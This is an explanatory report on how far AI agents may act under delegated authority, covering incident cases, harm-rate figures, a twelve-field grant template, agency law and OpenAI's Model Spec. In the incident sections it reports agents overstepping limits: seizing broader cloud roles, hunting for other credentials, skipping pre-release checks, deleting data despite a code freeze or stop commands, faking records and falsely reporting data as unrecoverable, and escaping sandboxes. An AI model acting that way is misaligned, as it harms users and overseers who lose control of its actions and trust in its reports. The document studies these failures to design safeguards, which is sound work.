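Zhu and Wang propose a second authorization after a provider delivers a resource. Their system quarantines the resource, determines what it would actually let the agent do, and releases it only if that access, combined with everything else the agent has acquired, fits the task. A policy could let an agent hold a credential for reading sensitive data or one for publishing, but not both, which blocks the combination before the agent has read or published anything. In tests, the system accepted all 20 harmless sequences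 and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. The guarantees depend on the provider reliably reporting what it delivered and on the agent being unable to use the resource outside the system. Some cloud companies already apply a narrower version. Amazon's cloud service, for example, requires separate permissions to start a server and to attach a particular set of rights to it.

In a near miss at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role that grants full administrative control over the whole cloud account. That role includes billing access, so a test that checked only whether the billing pages opened would have passed. Auto mode caught the mismatch between the request and the role.

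### Broader substitutes for a failed step

When a step fails, an agent usually looks for another way to reach the goal. The original step may have imposed a limit that nobody wrote down, and the substitute may not impose it. In another case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next. The user had no reason to add "keep this inside the company" to the original request, because using the internal drive already ensured it.

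The drive simply failed, but other failures are refusals, and two agents in Anthropic's log treated these as obstacles. One met an authentication error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files, where programs keep their settings, for other credentials. A check on file access would allow this search if the agent may read those files, and a service would accept any valid credential the agent found there, even if someone had issued it for a different task. The other agent was releasing software when a pre-release check failed, and it ran the release again with an option that skipped the check.

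*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes an AI coding tool used by engineers at Amazon. The tool decided to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment, and a 13-hour outage followed. Nobody had authorized the tool to choose that repair. A person making the same choice would probably have asked who else depended on the environment.

### Results shown to the wrong people

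An agent using one person's authority can reveal information to others who shouldn't see it. Kolhe takes an example from the OpenID Foundation, an industry body for digital identity. A chief financial officer puts an agent in a shared chat channel and lets it use the officer's own credentials. A junior analyst asks about the third-quarter pay budget. The agent retrieves budget spreadsheets, pay plans and executives' salary schedules, all of which the officer may read, and its reply shows the chief executive's salary to the analyst and everyone else in the channel.

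Kolhe proposes that software should first work out who will see the answer, then find the data they are all allowed to read, and give the agent a credential for only that data. This fixes the salary example, because the schedule would never reach the model. In large channels, however, the agent may have very little data to use, since every member must be allowed to read it. The proposal also assumes that people who are allowed to see all the sources are allowed to see anything the agent makes from them. The resignation list is a counterexample, even if its readers are allowed to open every calendar.

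An employee at Meta asked a technical question on an internal forum. An AI agent posted a reply that it should have shown only to the engineer using it, according to Ground News' *Cursor Beats Opus at 10x Less, Meta's Agent Goes Rogue*, a digest of press coverage. An engineer followed the agent's instructions, and employees gained access to sensitive data for two hours. The exposure seems to have come from the engineer acting on the advice, not from data in the post itself. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, while a spokesperson said that "no user data was mishandled".

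### The keyboard sale

In September 2026 Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let the AI agent Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, Muse had made a deal with a stranger, supplied Robb's address and, when the buyer arrived outside his home late at night, sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" Robb was out and knew nothing about it (Sataua, 2026, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*).

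Robb first told the Guardian that he had entered his address as the pickup location but had never let Muse share it with buyers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026). EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) later gave a fuller account. Robb had chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, and after reviewing the records with Meta, he learned that this permission covered a reply template containing his address. He had expected Muse to ask again before accepting an offer or arranging a visit.

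Muse's design explains why it didn't. The technology news site SiliconANGLE reports that when the agent proposes an action, Muse's control software checks for an existing permission that covers it and asks the user only if it finds none. One standing permission for Marketplace replies covered four actions with very different consequences: telling a buyer that a keyboard is still available, accepting an offer, revealing a home address and claiming that the seller is at home.

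David Singleton, a Meta executive, said the company's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". That can be true even though Robb never meant to permit the visit, because the controls enforced the permission as Meta had defined it. Robb says Meta intends to make the permission prompt clearer. That would help users understand what they are allowing, but it wouldn't let them allow answers to questions without also allowing a visit.

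Robb then told Muse to check with him before agreeing to any pickup, which was the rule he had wanted all along, according to NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*. The rule covers any agreement to a pickup, whatever messages lead to it. Having Muse ask about everything isn't a good alternative. At Muse's launch, Meta executives said that people who must approve every small action may start approving by reflex, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

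### Deleted databases

The best-known deletion by an agent is a less clear example of permitted steps adding up. In 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the software company Replit. Huang, citing Fortune, recounts that Lemkin set limits and wrote the main ones in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records about executives, created 4,000 fake user records, and falsely told Lemkin that the lost data could not be recovered. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, lists the case as destructive commands during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software.

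Huang interprets the case as a series of operations that were each plausible but that nobody examined as a whole. That may describe the fake records and the false answer, but a simpler explanation for the deletion is that the agent broke an explicit instruction. A per-call check that blocked destructive commands during the freeze could have prevented the deletion. The agent was technically able to delete records, and Lemkin's ban was only text that the model was supposed to follow.

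Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. The agent's memory system dropped that instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. According to Huang, it kept deleting them after several commands to stop, until Yue shut down the program.

A July 2026 entry in the AI Incident Database is a better example of permitted steps leading to an unauthorized result. The software engineer Bruno Lemos asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to generate sample data for testing on a local computer. The agent reportedly ran the project's tests and then cleaned up after them by emptying the table of users. Both steps are normal in testing, but the project's test settings pointed to the live database, so the cleanup destroyed real data. The agent had not checked which database it was emptying, and whoever wrote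 the settings had made the mistake possible. OpenAI later acknowledged reports of unauthorized deletions and said it was adding safeguards.

### How often it happens

The most detailed published figures come from Anthropic's August 2026 comparison of auto mode and manual approval. Among Claude Code sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for.

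The sessions came from May and June 2026, and only from accounts whose owners had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. A model then graded each flagged session on two scales from 0 to 10:

- **Severity.** A 0 meant an action that the user could fully reverse and that affected only the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from its database. A 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code.
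- **Explicitness.** This measured how clearly the user had asked for the action, in order to separate harm the user had requested from harm the agent had added.

The published percentages cover severity 7 and above. Anthropic found a gap in the same direction at every severity level it tested.

These percentages apply only to sessions that the safety systems had already flagged, so they do not measure how common such harm is across all sessions. Suppose, for illustration, that the systems flagged one manually approved session in a thousand. The 6.3% would then correspond to 63 harmful sessions per million. If they flagged one in ten, it would correspond to 6,300 per million. Neither figure would include harm in sessions that the systems missed. Anthropic's announcement does not give the proportion of sessions flagged or the number graded.

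The comparison between the two modes is also uncertain. In May and June auto mode wasn't yet the default, so the people using it may have differed from other users in experience or kind of work. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other, that mode's percentage would fall even if its agents behaved no better. The grades also cover unrequested harm of every kind, including single reckless commands, so we can't tell from them how often the harm came from combining permitted steps.

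The 6.3% does show that a person can approve an agent's steps without having asked for the outcome. Other figures from Anthropic help explain this. Users reject only 3% of requests to approve single actions, but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This fits the idea that people find it easier to object when they can see where the steps lead, though some of those plans were surely rejected for their quality and not their safety. Many users have also stopped reviewing single steps. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests. In June 2026, about 48% of active users of the command-line version had rules that let the agent run any command, or nearly any, without asking.

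Incident collections show only what kinds of overreach people have noticed. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, contains 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests of models' abilities, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that supplied them anonymously. METR believes most of the public cases occurred during real use. The count was still 44 after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

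That number isn't a rate either, because nobody knows how many sessions the cases came from. It also depends heavily on selection. METR found more than 100 solutions in its own tests that it judged to be cheating, but included only those it found most interesting after a quick review. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. That split may reflect how much each company publishes more than how its agents behave. METR also says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

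METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) defines overreach by how far an agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope and boundaries. This definition only partly overlaps with derived actions. It includes breaking out of a sandbox (an isolated environment for running software), which gives the agent access it didn't have. It excludes honest mistakes, such as emptying a live database that the agent believed was a test copy.

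The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research institute, found nearly 700 incidents in more than 18,000 transcripts that people shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026, according to *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. That is just under 4%, but people tend to post transcripts in which something odd happened rather than routine successes. The institute also counted several kinds of deceptive behaviour, whether or not the agent had exceeded its authority.

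Surveys produce much higher numbers because they count organizations that have had any incident. Kolhe cites a McKinsey finding that 80% of organizations have encountered risky behaviour from AI agents, such as improper data exposure and unauthorized system access. A company with one incident in a million tool calls would count the same as a company with one every day. Many organizations couldn't supply a better number. Huang cites figures showing that nearly 80% of those using autonomous AI can't trace what their systems are doing in real time, and that only 28% can reliably connect an agent's actions to a responsible person.

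## What must a functional grant specify?

Under its short grant, the office assistant had to total last quarter's travel costs by department and send the totals to the head of finance, without assessing any individual. The grant doesn't specify whether an outside auditor may have the report, how long the assistant may keep its notes, or whether a second agent may do part of the work. Everyday instructions have the same gaps. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of "Handle my travel", which doesn't specify a spending limit, whether non-refundable tickets are allowed, or who may see the traveller's identity documents.

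A full grant has twelve fields. It helps if each field pairs text that people can read with a value that software can compare, such as a name with an account number.

### Parties and purpose

A functional grant must first name the principal and the agent. If it names no principal, an investigator can trace an action to a service account but not to anyone who wanted it. Bradshaw (2026) points out in *Agent Authority* that such an account authenticates a program without naming a sponsor or describing a purpose. The principal must also hold the authority being delegated. A head of finance can probably delegate the use of expense claims, but the personnel department may control staff calendars. The protocol in *Provable Authority* (2026) could catch a grant that exceeds the principal's authority, because it checks agents against the same organizational record of authority that governs human delegates.

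A grant should identify the agent by model and version as well as by account, so that a replacement model doesn't inherit the grant unnoticed. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) includes the model and version in a digitally signed grant called a mandate. A software proxy between the agent and its tools checks every call against the mandate.

If a grant states no purpose, an agent can use valid credentials to make permitted requests for a task that nobody approved or that ended last week. *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a "Mission", a lasting record of one task that a person approved, and every token for the task refers to it. The draft explicitly does not cover whether a particular action serves the purpose. Racioppi's mandate has a purpose field, but the proxy only copies it into the log. Software can do little with a purpose like "report on travel costs",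 but it can check a period, a finished product and an end point. The purpose should therefore state all three: "Report what each department spent on travel from July 1 to September 30. The task ends when the head of finance receives the report."

### Results, data and recipients

A grant should define permitted effects by their results rather than by a list of tools, because the same tools can produce either the travel report or the resignation list. The description must be exact. In a hypothetical case in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Emily, an employee, tells an assistant to "get" her access to a dashboard. The assistant could do this in several ways, some of which it shouldn't use, so the company limits it to submitting one request for viewing access.

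A grant can be just as exact without naming an action. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, which describes an open standard for purchases by agents, gives an example in which a user lists acceptable products by number. The order must contain one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. An order fails if it has both pairs of shoes or no socks. The travel grant can similarly fix the shape of a table, so that software can reject a document with a column of names. Software can't check prose as easily, which is a reason to keep the prose short.

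The next field specifies what the agent may do with each source of data and with anything it derives from that source. If the field covers only the source, the limits on calendars stop applying once the assistant has turned the calendars into notes. An information-flow label, a mark that travels with data into whatever an agent computes from it, can keep the limits in force. The grant must also specify where the limits end, since nobody could use a finished report that remained subject to every rule about calendars. Even a total can reveal one person's expenses if, for example, only one person in the legal department travelled. The grant can therefore require the assistant to merge small departments into one row.

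If the grant names no recipients, the agent may write to anyone the mail system allows. If it identifies a recipient by title, such as "the head of finance", the agent still needs an address to send the mail. If someone else takes over the post during the task, the title and the address refer to different people, so the grant has to specify whether the title or the address determines the recipient. The grant should also cover indirect recipients, because saving a report in a shared folder gives it to everyone who can open the folder.

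### Combinations and running totals

A grant should define forbidden combinations of actions in terms of events that software records, as in "after reading any calendar entry, send nothing that names a member of staff". Such rules are hard to draft, but even one that overlaps with the grant's other fields is useful, because it still applies if someone later adds a recipient.

Cumulative limits cap money, records and irreversible acts for the whole task. Their effect depends on what the software counts. Cruz (2026), *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0*, a draft that expired in August, applies request limits to each token, so an agent with a new token starts again from zero. Dakota, a payments company, gives each payee a separate budget. Adding a payee therefore raises the total an agent can spend even if the existing budgets stay the same, and Dakota requires an overall ceiling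 before it accepts the addition.

People and software can also read the same number differently. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum in an amount limit as a whole number of cents, but the example beside the definition gives it as 100.50. A person would read that as $100.50, while software that follows the definition would reject it or read it as about one dollar. A clear limit specifies the currency, the unit, the period, which agents share the limit, and when an action counts towards it. In *Provable Authority*, an amount counts once it is reserved, before the agent acts.

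### New resources and second agents

A grant should list what the agent may create, because a new permission, account, shared link, scheduled job or mail-forwarding rule can keep working after the task ends. Biometric Update describes a test in which someone told an assistant that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request it was supposed to file and tried to grant the access itself. For each kind of thing the agent may create, the grant should give a maximum number, an owner and a deletion date.

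Further delegation needs its own field because a second agent may otherwise receive the first agent's full authority, or a copy of each limit. Racioppi accepts a second mandate only if it is no wider than the first:

Σ′ ⊆ Σ, Γ′ ⊇ Γ, V′ ⊆ V

Here Σ is the set of permitted calls with their limits, Γ is the set of conditions, and V is the period of validity. A prime (′) marks the second agent's mandate. The second agent may make only calls that the first may make, must meet every condition that binds the first, and has a mandate that lasts no longer than the first agent's. If the first agent needs a person's confirmation for a step, the second does too.

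The rule doesn't settle how several agents share a quota, which Racioppi lists among the design's open problems. The comparison also works only if both services describe permissions in the same terms, and according to *AI Identity* (2026), they have no shared vocabulary for this. "None" is the wording that people and machines are least likely to read differently. A grant that does allow delegation should name the other agents and state how they divide each limit.

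### Ending, changing and recording the grant

A grant without an expiry date stays in force after the reason for it has ended. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish the task. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), another draft standard for purchases, allows about 15 minutes when the user confirms the final order, and between 24 hours and 30 days when the agent shops alone. The grant should state its expiry date, time and time zone, and any event that ends it early.

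A grant should specify what happens when the principal revokes it, because revocation may not stop everything at once. Under McGuinness's draft, revocation stops the agent from getting new tokens but doesn't undo finished actions, and a service that doesn't check for revocation may accept an existing token until it expires. Racioppi's proxy refuses calls when its list of revocations is too old. Bucci and Lu point out that a revocation can always arrive while an action is under way. The grant should say whether the agent may finish that action and what happens to its drafts. If a second agent also works for other people, revocation should end only its work on this task. Zhou and Zhang's VERA system withdraws one link in a chain of delegation and keeps a shared agent available to anyone with another valid route to it.

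If the grant doesn't say who may widen it, whoever is talking to the agent may end up deciding. While Emily's request is pending, she asks the assistant to "just give" her access. Her sign-in and earlier confirmation are both valid, but neither lets her approve access. For riskier requests, Biometric Update recommends a confirmation that the agent can't produce itself, such as a fingerprint check. Bradshaw would treat any new tool or source of data as a formal change request rather than a small edit to the agent's instructions. Narrowing a grant can be easier. For example, Dakota always lets users remove a payee, because that can only reduce what the agent may spend.

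The last field is the record. An investigator can see from a list of tool calls what happened but not why the agent was allowed to do it, so each entry should identify the version of the grant that applied. The agent must not be able to edit the record, and *Delegation Rights* (2026) adds that the user should be able to read it. The record can become a second collection of personnel data, so Racioppi replaces sensitive values with a kind of digital fingerprint, which an auditor can later compare with the original.

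### Published templates

No published template has all twelve fields. The smallest, in Biometric Update, records the agent, Emily's account, the dashboard and one permitted action. The authority lapses if the agent doesn't use it, and changing the dashboard or access level requires a new confirmation. The template has no fields for data use or combinations, but these matter less here than in a long task because the system accepts the request only once.

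*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) covers standing work instead of single requests. A security team fills in one row per workflow, stating how independently the AI may perform each kind of action, who answers for it, where a person can approve or reverse an action, what harm remains possible, which events reopen the decision, and when it expires. In Zeltser's example, an agent removes phishing messages from mailboxes. Reading every mailbox is safe in the sense that it changes nothing, but a wrong deletion may destroy a legitimate message, so the team can leave the reading to the agent and require approval for deletions. The matrix has no column for what the agent may infer from everyone's mail.

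Payment mandates are the most exact about limits. An earlier form from AP2 also stated a purpose in the user's own words. Its example reads "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size", requires the shop to accept returns and sets an expiry time, but has no price limit. Software can't check whether shoes are "cool". The current version replaces the description with lists of acceptable products and merchants, and it can set a price range, a total budget and a number of repeat payments. Mastercard keeps both limits and a description. Software enforces the amount and the merchant, while the brand, colour and size are only informational. If a user asks for "a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse" without listing products, an order with a child's racket for $295 could satisfy every enforced limit.

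| Field | Biometric Update | Zeltser | AP2, current version | Racioppi | Cruz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal and agent | Both | Accountable person | Both | Both | Both |
| Purpose | No | Name of workflow | No | In the log only | A label |
| Effects as results | One named request | No, kinds of action | Products to buy | No, tools | No, actions |
| Uses of data and derived facts | No | No | No | No | Sensitivity of sources only |
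| Recipients | The user's account | No | Merchants and payees | If the tool has such a setting | Web domains |
| Forbidden combinations | No | No | Only within one order | No | No |
| Cumulative limits | One use | No | Money and number of payments | Counts and totals | Requests per token |
| New resources | No | No | No | No | No |
| Further delegation | No | No | Left for later | Must narrow | Maximum depth |
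| Expiry and revocation | Expiry | Expiry and review | Expiry | Both | Expiry, optional revocation |
| Who may widen | User confirms changes | Security leader | User approves each mandate | Principal signs | No |
| Record | Protected log | No | Receipts | Protected log | Tracking numbers |

The templates cover fields that a per-call check can use, such as the agent, the amount and the date, better than they cover derived facts, combinations and new resources. Those last three fields would prevent the resignation list or a forgotten shared link. Racioppi's proposal comes closest to the full list, but it explicitly leaves out misuse that satisfies every written condition. It is also still being built and has no test results.

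### A grant for the travel report

The grant below fills in every field for the office assistant. The account numbers and dates are invented.

| Field | Wording |
|---|---|
| Principal and agent | The company, through its head of finance (account E-0412), authorizes the office assistant (account A-07), running the model version that IT approved on September 1, 2026. |
| Purpose | Report what each department spent on business travel from July 1 to September 30, 2026, inclusive. The task ends when the head of finance receives the report. |
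| Permitted effects | One report, with a table and a note. The table has one row per department and columns for fares, hotels and other costs. The note explains in at most 200 words how the assistant reached the totals. One message delivers the report. The assistant may put questions to the head of finance in the task window. |
| Uses of data | Claims: add up amounts. Calendar entries marked as trips: match claims to trips. Directory: find each claimant's department. No other use. The assistant does not assess, compare or rank individuals, even in its notes. It reports departments with fewer than five travellers together, as "other". These limits cover everything the assistant derives from the data, except the finished report. |
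| Recipients | The holder of account E-0412, and nobody else. |
| Forbidden combinations | After reading any calendar entry, the assistant sends nothing that names a member of staff other than the recipient. |
| Cumulative limits | Money: none. Records: at most 5,000 claims and 5,000 calendar entries. Irreversible acts: one message. A retry of the identical message counts as the same message. No changes to existing records. |
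| New resources | One document, in a folder that only the assistant and account E-0412 can open. Working notes, which the assistant deletes when the task ends. No links, accounts, credentials, scheduled jobs or mail rules. |
| Further delegation | None. |
| Expiry and revocation | The grant expires when the task ends or at 18:00 UTC on October 16, 2026, whichever comes first. The heads of finance, personnel and security may each revoke it sooner. The assistant then stops at once and sends nothing. |
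| Who may widen it | The head of finance, by signing a new version outside the task window. Any new use of calendars or the directory also needs the signature of the head of personnel. |
| Record | Every call, including refused ones, with its time, any recipient and the version of the grant. The assistant cannot edit the log. The log refers to personnel records by number and holds no copies. The company keeps it for one year. |

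Some of the wording is there so that software can enforce the grant correctly. Without "other than the recipient", for instance, a filter that looks for names would reject a message that greets the head of finance by name.

### Six proposed actions

| Proposed action | Decision | Deciding field |
|---|---|---|
| Total the claims by department | Allowed | Permitted effects |
| Match calendars to claims to find missing receipts | Matching allowed, search refused | Uses of data |
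| Rank staff by likelihood of resigning | Refused | Uses of data |
| Mail the report to an outside auditor | Refused | Recipients |
| Create a shared link for the auditor | Refused | New resources |
| Hand half the work to a second agent | Refused | Further delegation |

Even the totals can be ambiguous or reveal too much. Someone may have moved from sales to legal in August, but the directory shows only the current department. And if legal is the only department with fewer than five travellers, the "other" row contains only legal's figures. The grant needs a further rule for that case, such as adding the next smallest department to the row.

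The missing receipts are the hardest case. The assistant may match claims to trips to get the totals right, and will find trips without receipts as it does so. Searching for such trips is a different use of the same data, but the tool calls look identical. Listing the people concerned would break the rule against naming staff. A sentence saying that 14 trips have no receipts probably belongs in the note, because it shows the head of finance how complete the totals are. A reader could reasonably disagree, since the grant specifies only that the note explains how the assistant reached the totals.

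The grant clearly bans ranking staff, and its purpose also rules out the resignation list. It is less clear which questions the assistant may ask. It could write in the task window, "Ms. Ortiz has claimed nothing since July. Is a claim missing?" The question concerns the accuracy of the totals, but it also hints that Ms. Ortiz may be about to leave. A person would probably count this as sending something that names a member of staff, but software that monitors only outgoing mail would not detect it. The grant should define "send" to include the task window and require the assistant to refer to claims by number.

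The grant doesn't allow the assistant to mail the report to the auditor, but the head of finance can forward it. If the head of finance types "send it to the auditor too", the assistant still needs a new version of the grant before it can do so. It isn't clear whether the head of personnel has to sign that version. The report draws on calendars, so a new recipient might count as a new use of them. But the finished report is exempt from the limits on data, which suggests that one signature is enough.

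Even if the auditor became a recipient, the assistant would still not be allowed to use a shared link, because the link could keep working after the grant expires and the auditor could pass it to someone else. Some mail services automatically turn large attachments into links, and the grant is unclear about whether this counts as the assistant creating one.

The ban on delegation depends on what counts as an agent. It plainly covers a second office assistant. It may or may not cover a copy of the same model that the assistant starts for part of the work, or a spreadsheet program with a language model inside. If the company allows a second agent, it has to amend more than one field of the grant. For example, it could give the second agent access to the claims of half the departments but no calendars, and count both agents' reading towards the same limit of 5,000 claims.

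### The cost of writing grants

The grant is about 400 words long, compared with 29 for the short version, and still leaves several points open. Writing it could take longer than producing the report, which an agent can do in minutes. The effort is easier to justify when the task recurs, because next quarter the company only needs to change the dates and check that nothing else has changed. Zeltser would fill in rows only for workflows where mistakes are damaging or hard to reverse. McGuinness advises against using a Mission for a single request, where it adds overhead without benefit, but recommends a separate Mission for each larger task rather than one broad grant. A company that follows this advice will have narrower grants but more of them to approve, and people who approve many grants may stop reading them.

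Adding detail to a grant doesn't help with steps that nobody can foresee. The IETF's *Authorization use cases* (2026), a draft from the body that sets internet standards, notes that an agent's exact needs may become clear only as it plans and carries out a task. A detailed grant will then stop legitimate work until someone widens it. Nobody knows how often this would happen. Racioppi plans to measure what share of real authorization needs fits a fixed vocabulary of conditions, but has not yet published a result.

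Many organizations would have little existing policy to build on. Zeltser cites a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organization, in which 39% of organizations described informal use of generative AI for security tasks with no policy, while 41% said they used it under strict policy.

No single person in a company is likely to know enough to write the whole grant. For the travel report, the head of finance knows the purpose and the recipients. The personnel department, or a privacy officer if there is one, knows which uses of their calendars staff would object to. A security engineer knows which limits the software can enforce and what the agent's tools can create. Zeltser gives ownership of the matrix to the security leader. That suits security work, but a security leader would have no particular knowledge of the travel costs or personnel records that the travel grant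 covers. It seems better for the head of finance to own the grant and the other two to sign off on their own fields.

Someone also has to translate the agreed wording into software settings. Bucci and Lu warn that a translator may interpret ambiguous wording differently from the people who wrote the policy, and that the settings may become outdated when the policy changes. Two products may translate the same request differently. McGuinness deliberately doesn't standardize how software derives permissions from a task, but suggests that an industry could agree on templates for common types of task.

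A language model can write the first draft of a grant. Under AP2, the shopping agent drafts the mandate, and the user approves it on a screen controlled by ordinary software rather than a model. This saves effort, but it means the agent proposes the limits on its own work. A missing combination rule in a page-long grant is much easier to overlook than a wrong price in a short order, so somebody other than the agent should supply the list of fields.

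Testing a grant before signing it takes fairly little work. Biometric Update suggests running Emily's request three ways: with proper approval, with pressure to skip the approval, and with a connection that fails halfway. A company could do something similar by having the head of finance, the head of personnel and the software separately decide whether the grant allows each of the six actions above. The grant's wording needs revision wherever their answers differ.

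## What may an agent do when the grant is silent?

The 400-word grant for the travel report doesn't cover claims in foreign currencies. The company could add a sentence that lets the assistant convert euros to dollars, but someone would still have to choose between the exchange rate on the day of the trip and the rate on the day of the claim. Written instructions always leave some choices open, and the assistant has to settle them before it can make a tool call, even what to name the file.

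A longer list doesn't solve this, partly because one act fits many descriptions. The same command can be described as "delete a branch", "free some space on the server" or "destroy a colleague's unfinished work". A principal who permits the act under the first description may never have considered the third. An agent also comes across facts that nobody knew when writing the grant, such as an expense claim with no matching trip.

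Every grant therefore needs a default for acts it doesn't mention. The principal can:

- forbid whatever the grant doesn't list;
- permit whatever the task requires or normally involves;
- have the agent ask;
- let the agent judge what the principal would want.

Letting an agent use its own judgment allows it to do more than limiting it to what the task involves. For example, an assistant preparing a travel report could justify making a list of likely resignations because it expects the head of finance to welcome one, even though a travel report neither requires nor normally includes such a list.

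### Implied authority in agency law

People who act for others also get incomplete instructions, and US law has well-developed rules for what they may do. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that courts often follow, sets out these rules. Under section 2.01, agents have actual authority if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has communicated to them, that the principal wants them to act as they do. Under section 2.02, this authority covers acts that the principal named or implied, and acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, as the agents reasonably understand them when deciding how to act. Authority is express when the principal puts it into words, and implied when it follows from the words, the task or the circumstances.

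A bookkeeper who has to total the travel costs has implied authority to convert expenses in euros, because the total requires it and any head of finance would expect it.

The agent's belief has to rest on the principal's own words or conduct. Text that a stranger plants in an expense claim gives the assistant no actual authority, however convincing it looks. (A separate doctrine, apparent authority, protects outsiders who reasonably rely on an appearance of authority that the principal created.)

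The belief must also be reasonable for someone in the agent's position, given the context and everything the agent has notice of. Anthropic's incident log includes the request "clean up old branches". A programmer who knows that colleagues keep work on the team's server can't reasonably take this to include their branches. But suppose the team has always used the phrase for a monthly purge of the server. The programmer may then have authority to delete server branches even if the user meant only local copies this time, because the principal bears the risk of a reasonable misreading.

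The Restatement's commentary adds that an act's consequences can cast doubt on whether the principal authorized it. Its examples are crimes and other legal wrongs, acts such as gifts that bring the principal no economic benefit, and acts with serious legal consequences beyond the transaction the principal asked for. A reasonable agent would expect the principal to want a say in these.

This test is harder to apply to software. A language model may be able to describe every option of the command that deletes branches but have no information that a colleague on leave has half a project on the server. It's unclear what a "reasonable person in the agent's position" would be for such a model. Courts also apply the test afterward, with evidence and time, while an agent or a permission check has to apply it before the agent acts.

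### Acts that need express words

When a grant is silent, the law rules out some acts. A power of attorney is a document in which one person, the principal, appoints another to manage property or other affairs. The *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model statute that more than half the US states have adopted, lists acts that the appointed person may do only if the document expressly grants the power. They include making gifts, changing who inherits an account or an insurance payment, creating or revoking a trust, and delegating the authority to someone else. Under section 201, even a document that grants authority to do everything the principal could do doesn't authorize these acts.

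These acts could use up the principal's property or undo the principal's plans for passing it on. The principal may also be too ill to notice or object, much as a user may be asleep while an AI agent works overnight. Unless the document provides otherwise, agents who aren't the principal's spouse, ancestor or descendant can't give themselves the principal's property, even with an express power to make gifts. The statute's optional form has the principal initial each grave power separately, below a warning. By contrast, Matt Robb's single "Allow Always" for Marketplace replies covered both answering questions and giving out a home address.

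OpenAI (2025) took a similar approach in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, a public document on how the company wants its models to behave. It prohibited "high-risk activities" unless the applicable instructions explicitly authorize them. Its examples were hacking, deception, acquiring resources, starting sub-agents and self-modification. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model checks actions against more than twenty block rules from Anthropic, including rules against destroying or exfiltrating data, turning off logs, changing the agent's own permissions and skipping review.

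The two companies' lists and the statute suggest a list for office and coding agents. The wording in the last column is invented.

| Act that needs express words | Nearest act in the statute | Words that would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Hand work to another agent | Delegating the authority | "Agent A-09 may total the sales department's claims." |
| Send data to someone the principal never named | Making a gift | "Send a copy to the outside auditor." |
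| Change who receives future payments or messages | Changing a beneficiary | "Pay this supplier at the new account ending in 4410." |
| Widen its own access | Taking the principal's property | "Give yourself read access to billing." |
| Destroy the only copy of something | None | "Delete the branch login-test, including the unfinished work." |
| Turn off a log or skip a safety check | None | "Release this version without the pre-release check." |
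| Assess a named person | None | "Rank the applicants by years of experience." |

The last row is included because the assistant can produce the resignation list without doing anything else in the table. A list of grave acts that covers only damage to systems and money would leave this out.

General words shouldn't count as express permission, however emphatic they are. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* recounts an example from OpenAI's 2026 edition. A user tells the model to get a $150 airline change fee waived by any means. Customer service says that only bereaved travellers qualify for an exception. The model may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay the fee.

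A list of actions that need explicit permission has to stay short, or the agent will need permission for everything. The list also goes out of date as practice changes. For example, coding agents now routinely start sub-agents.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

In the 2025 edition, OpenAI required the model to act within a "scope of autonomy" shared with the user. The scope set which sub-goals the model could pursue, which side effects were acceptable (including money, time and access to data), and when the model had to pause for approval. OpenAI wanted the scope recorded in a partly structured form, with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time, the maximum cost and free text. Every scope needed a time limit, after which the model had to stop until someone confirmed a new scope. Sub-agents had to work under the same scope.

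Actions outside the scope were forbidden by default, with "no exceptions" even for an action that seemed to serve the user's interests. The model could only propose a wider scope and wait. It could also pursue only goals that the instructions stated or logically required. If a user was having trouble with a colleague, for example, the model could suggest what to say but was never to message the colleague on its own.

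Inside the scope, the model was expected by default to decide some things itself and ask the user about others. It had to keep side effects small, prefer steps it could reverse, and make assumptions that would be acceptable under any plausible reading of the request. OpenAI also warned against scopes so narrow that users get into the habit of confirming everything.

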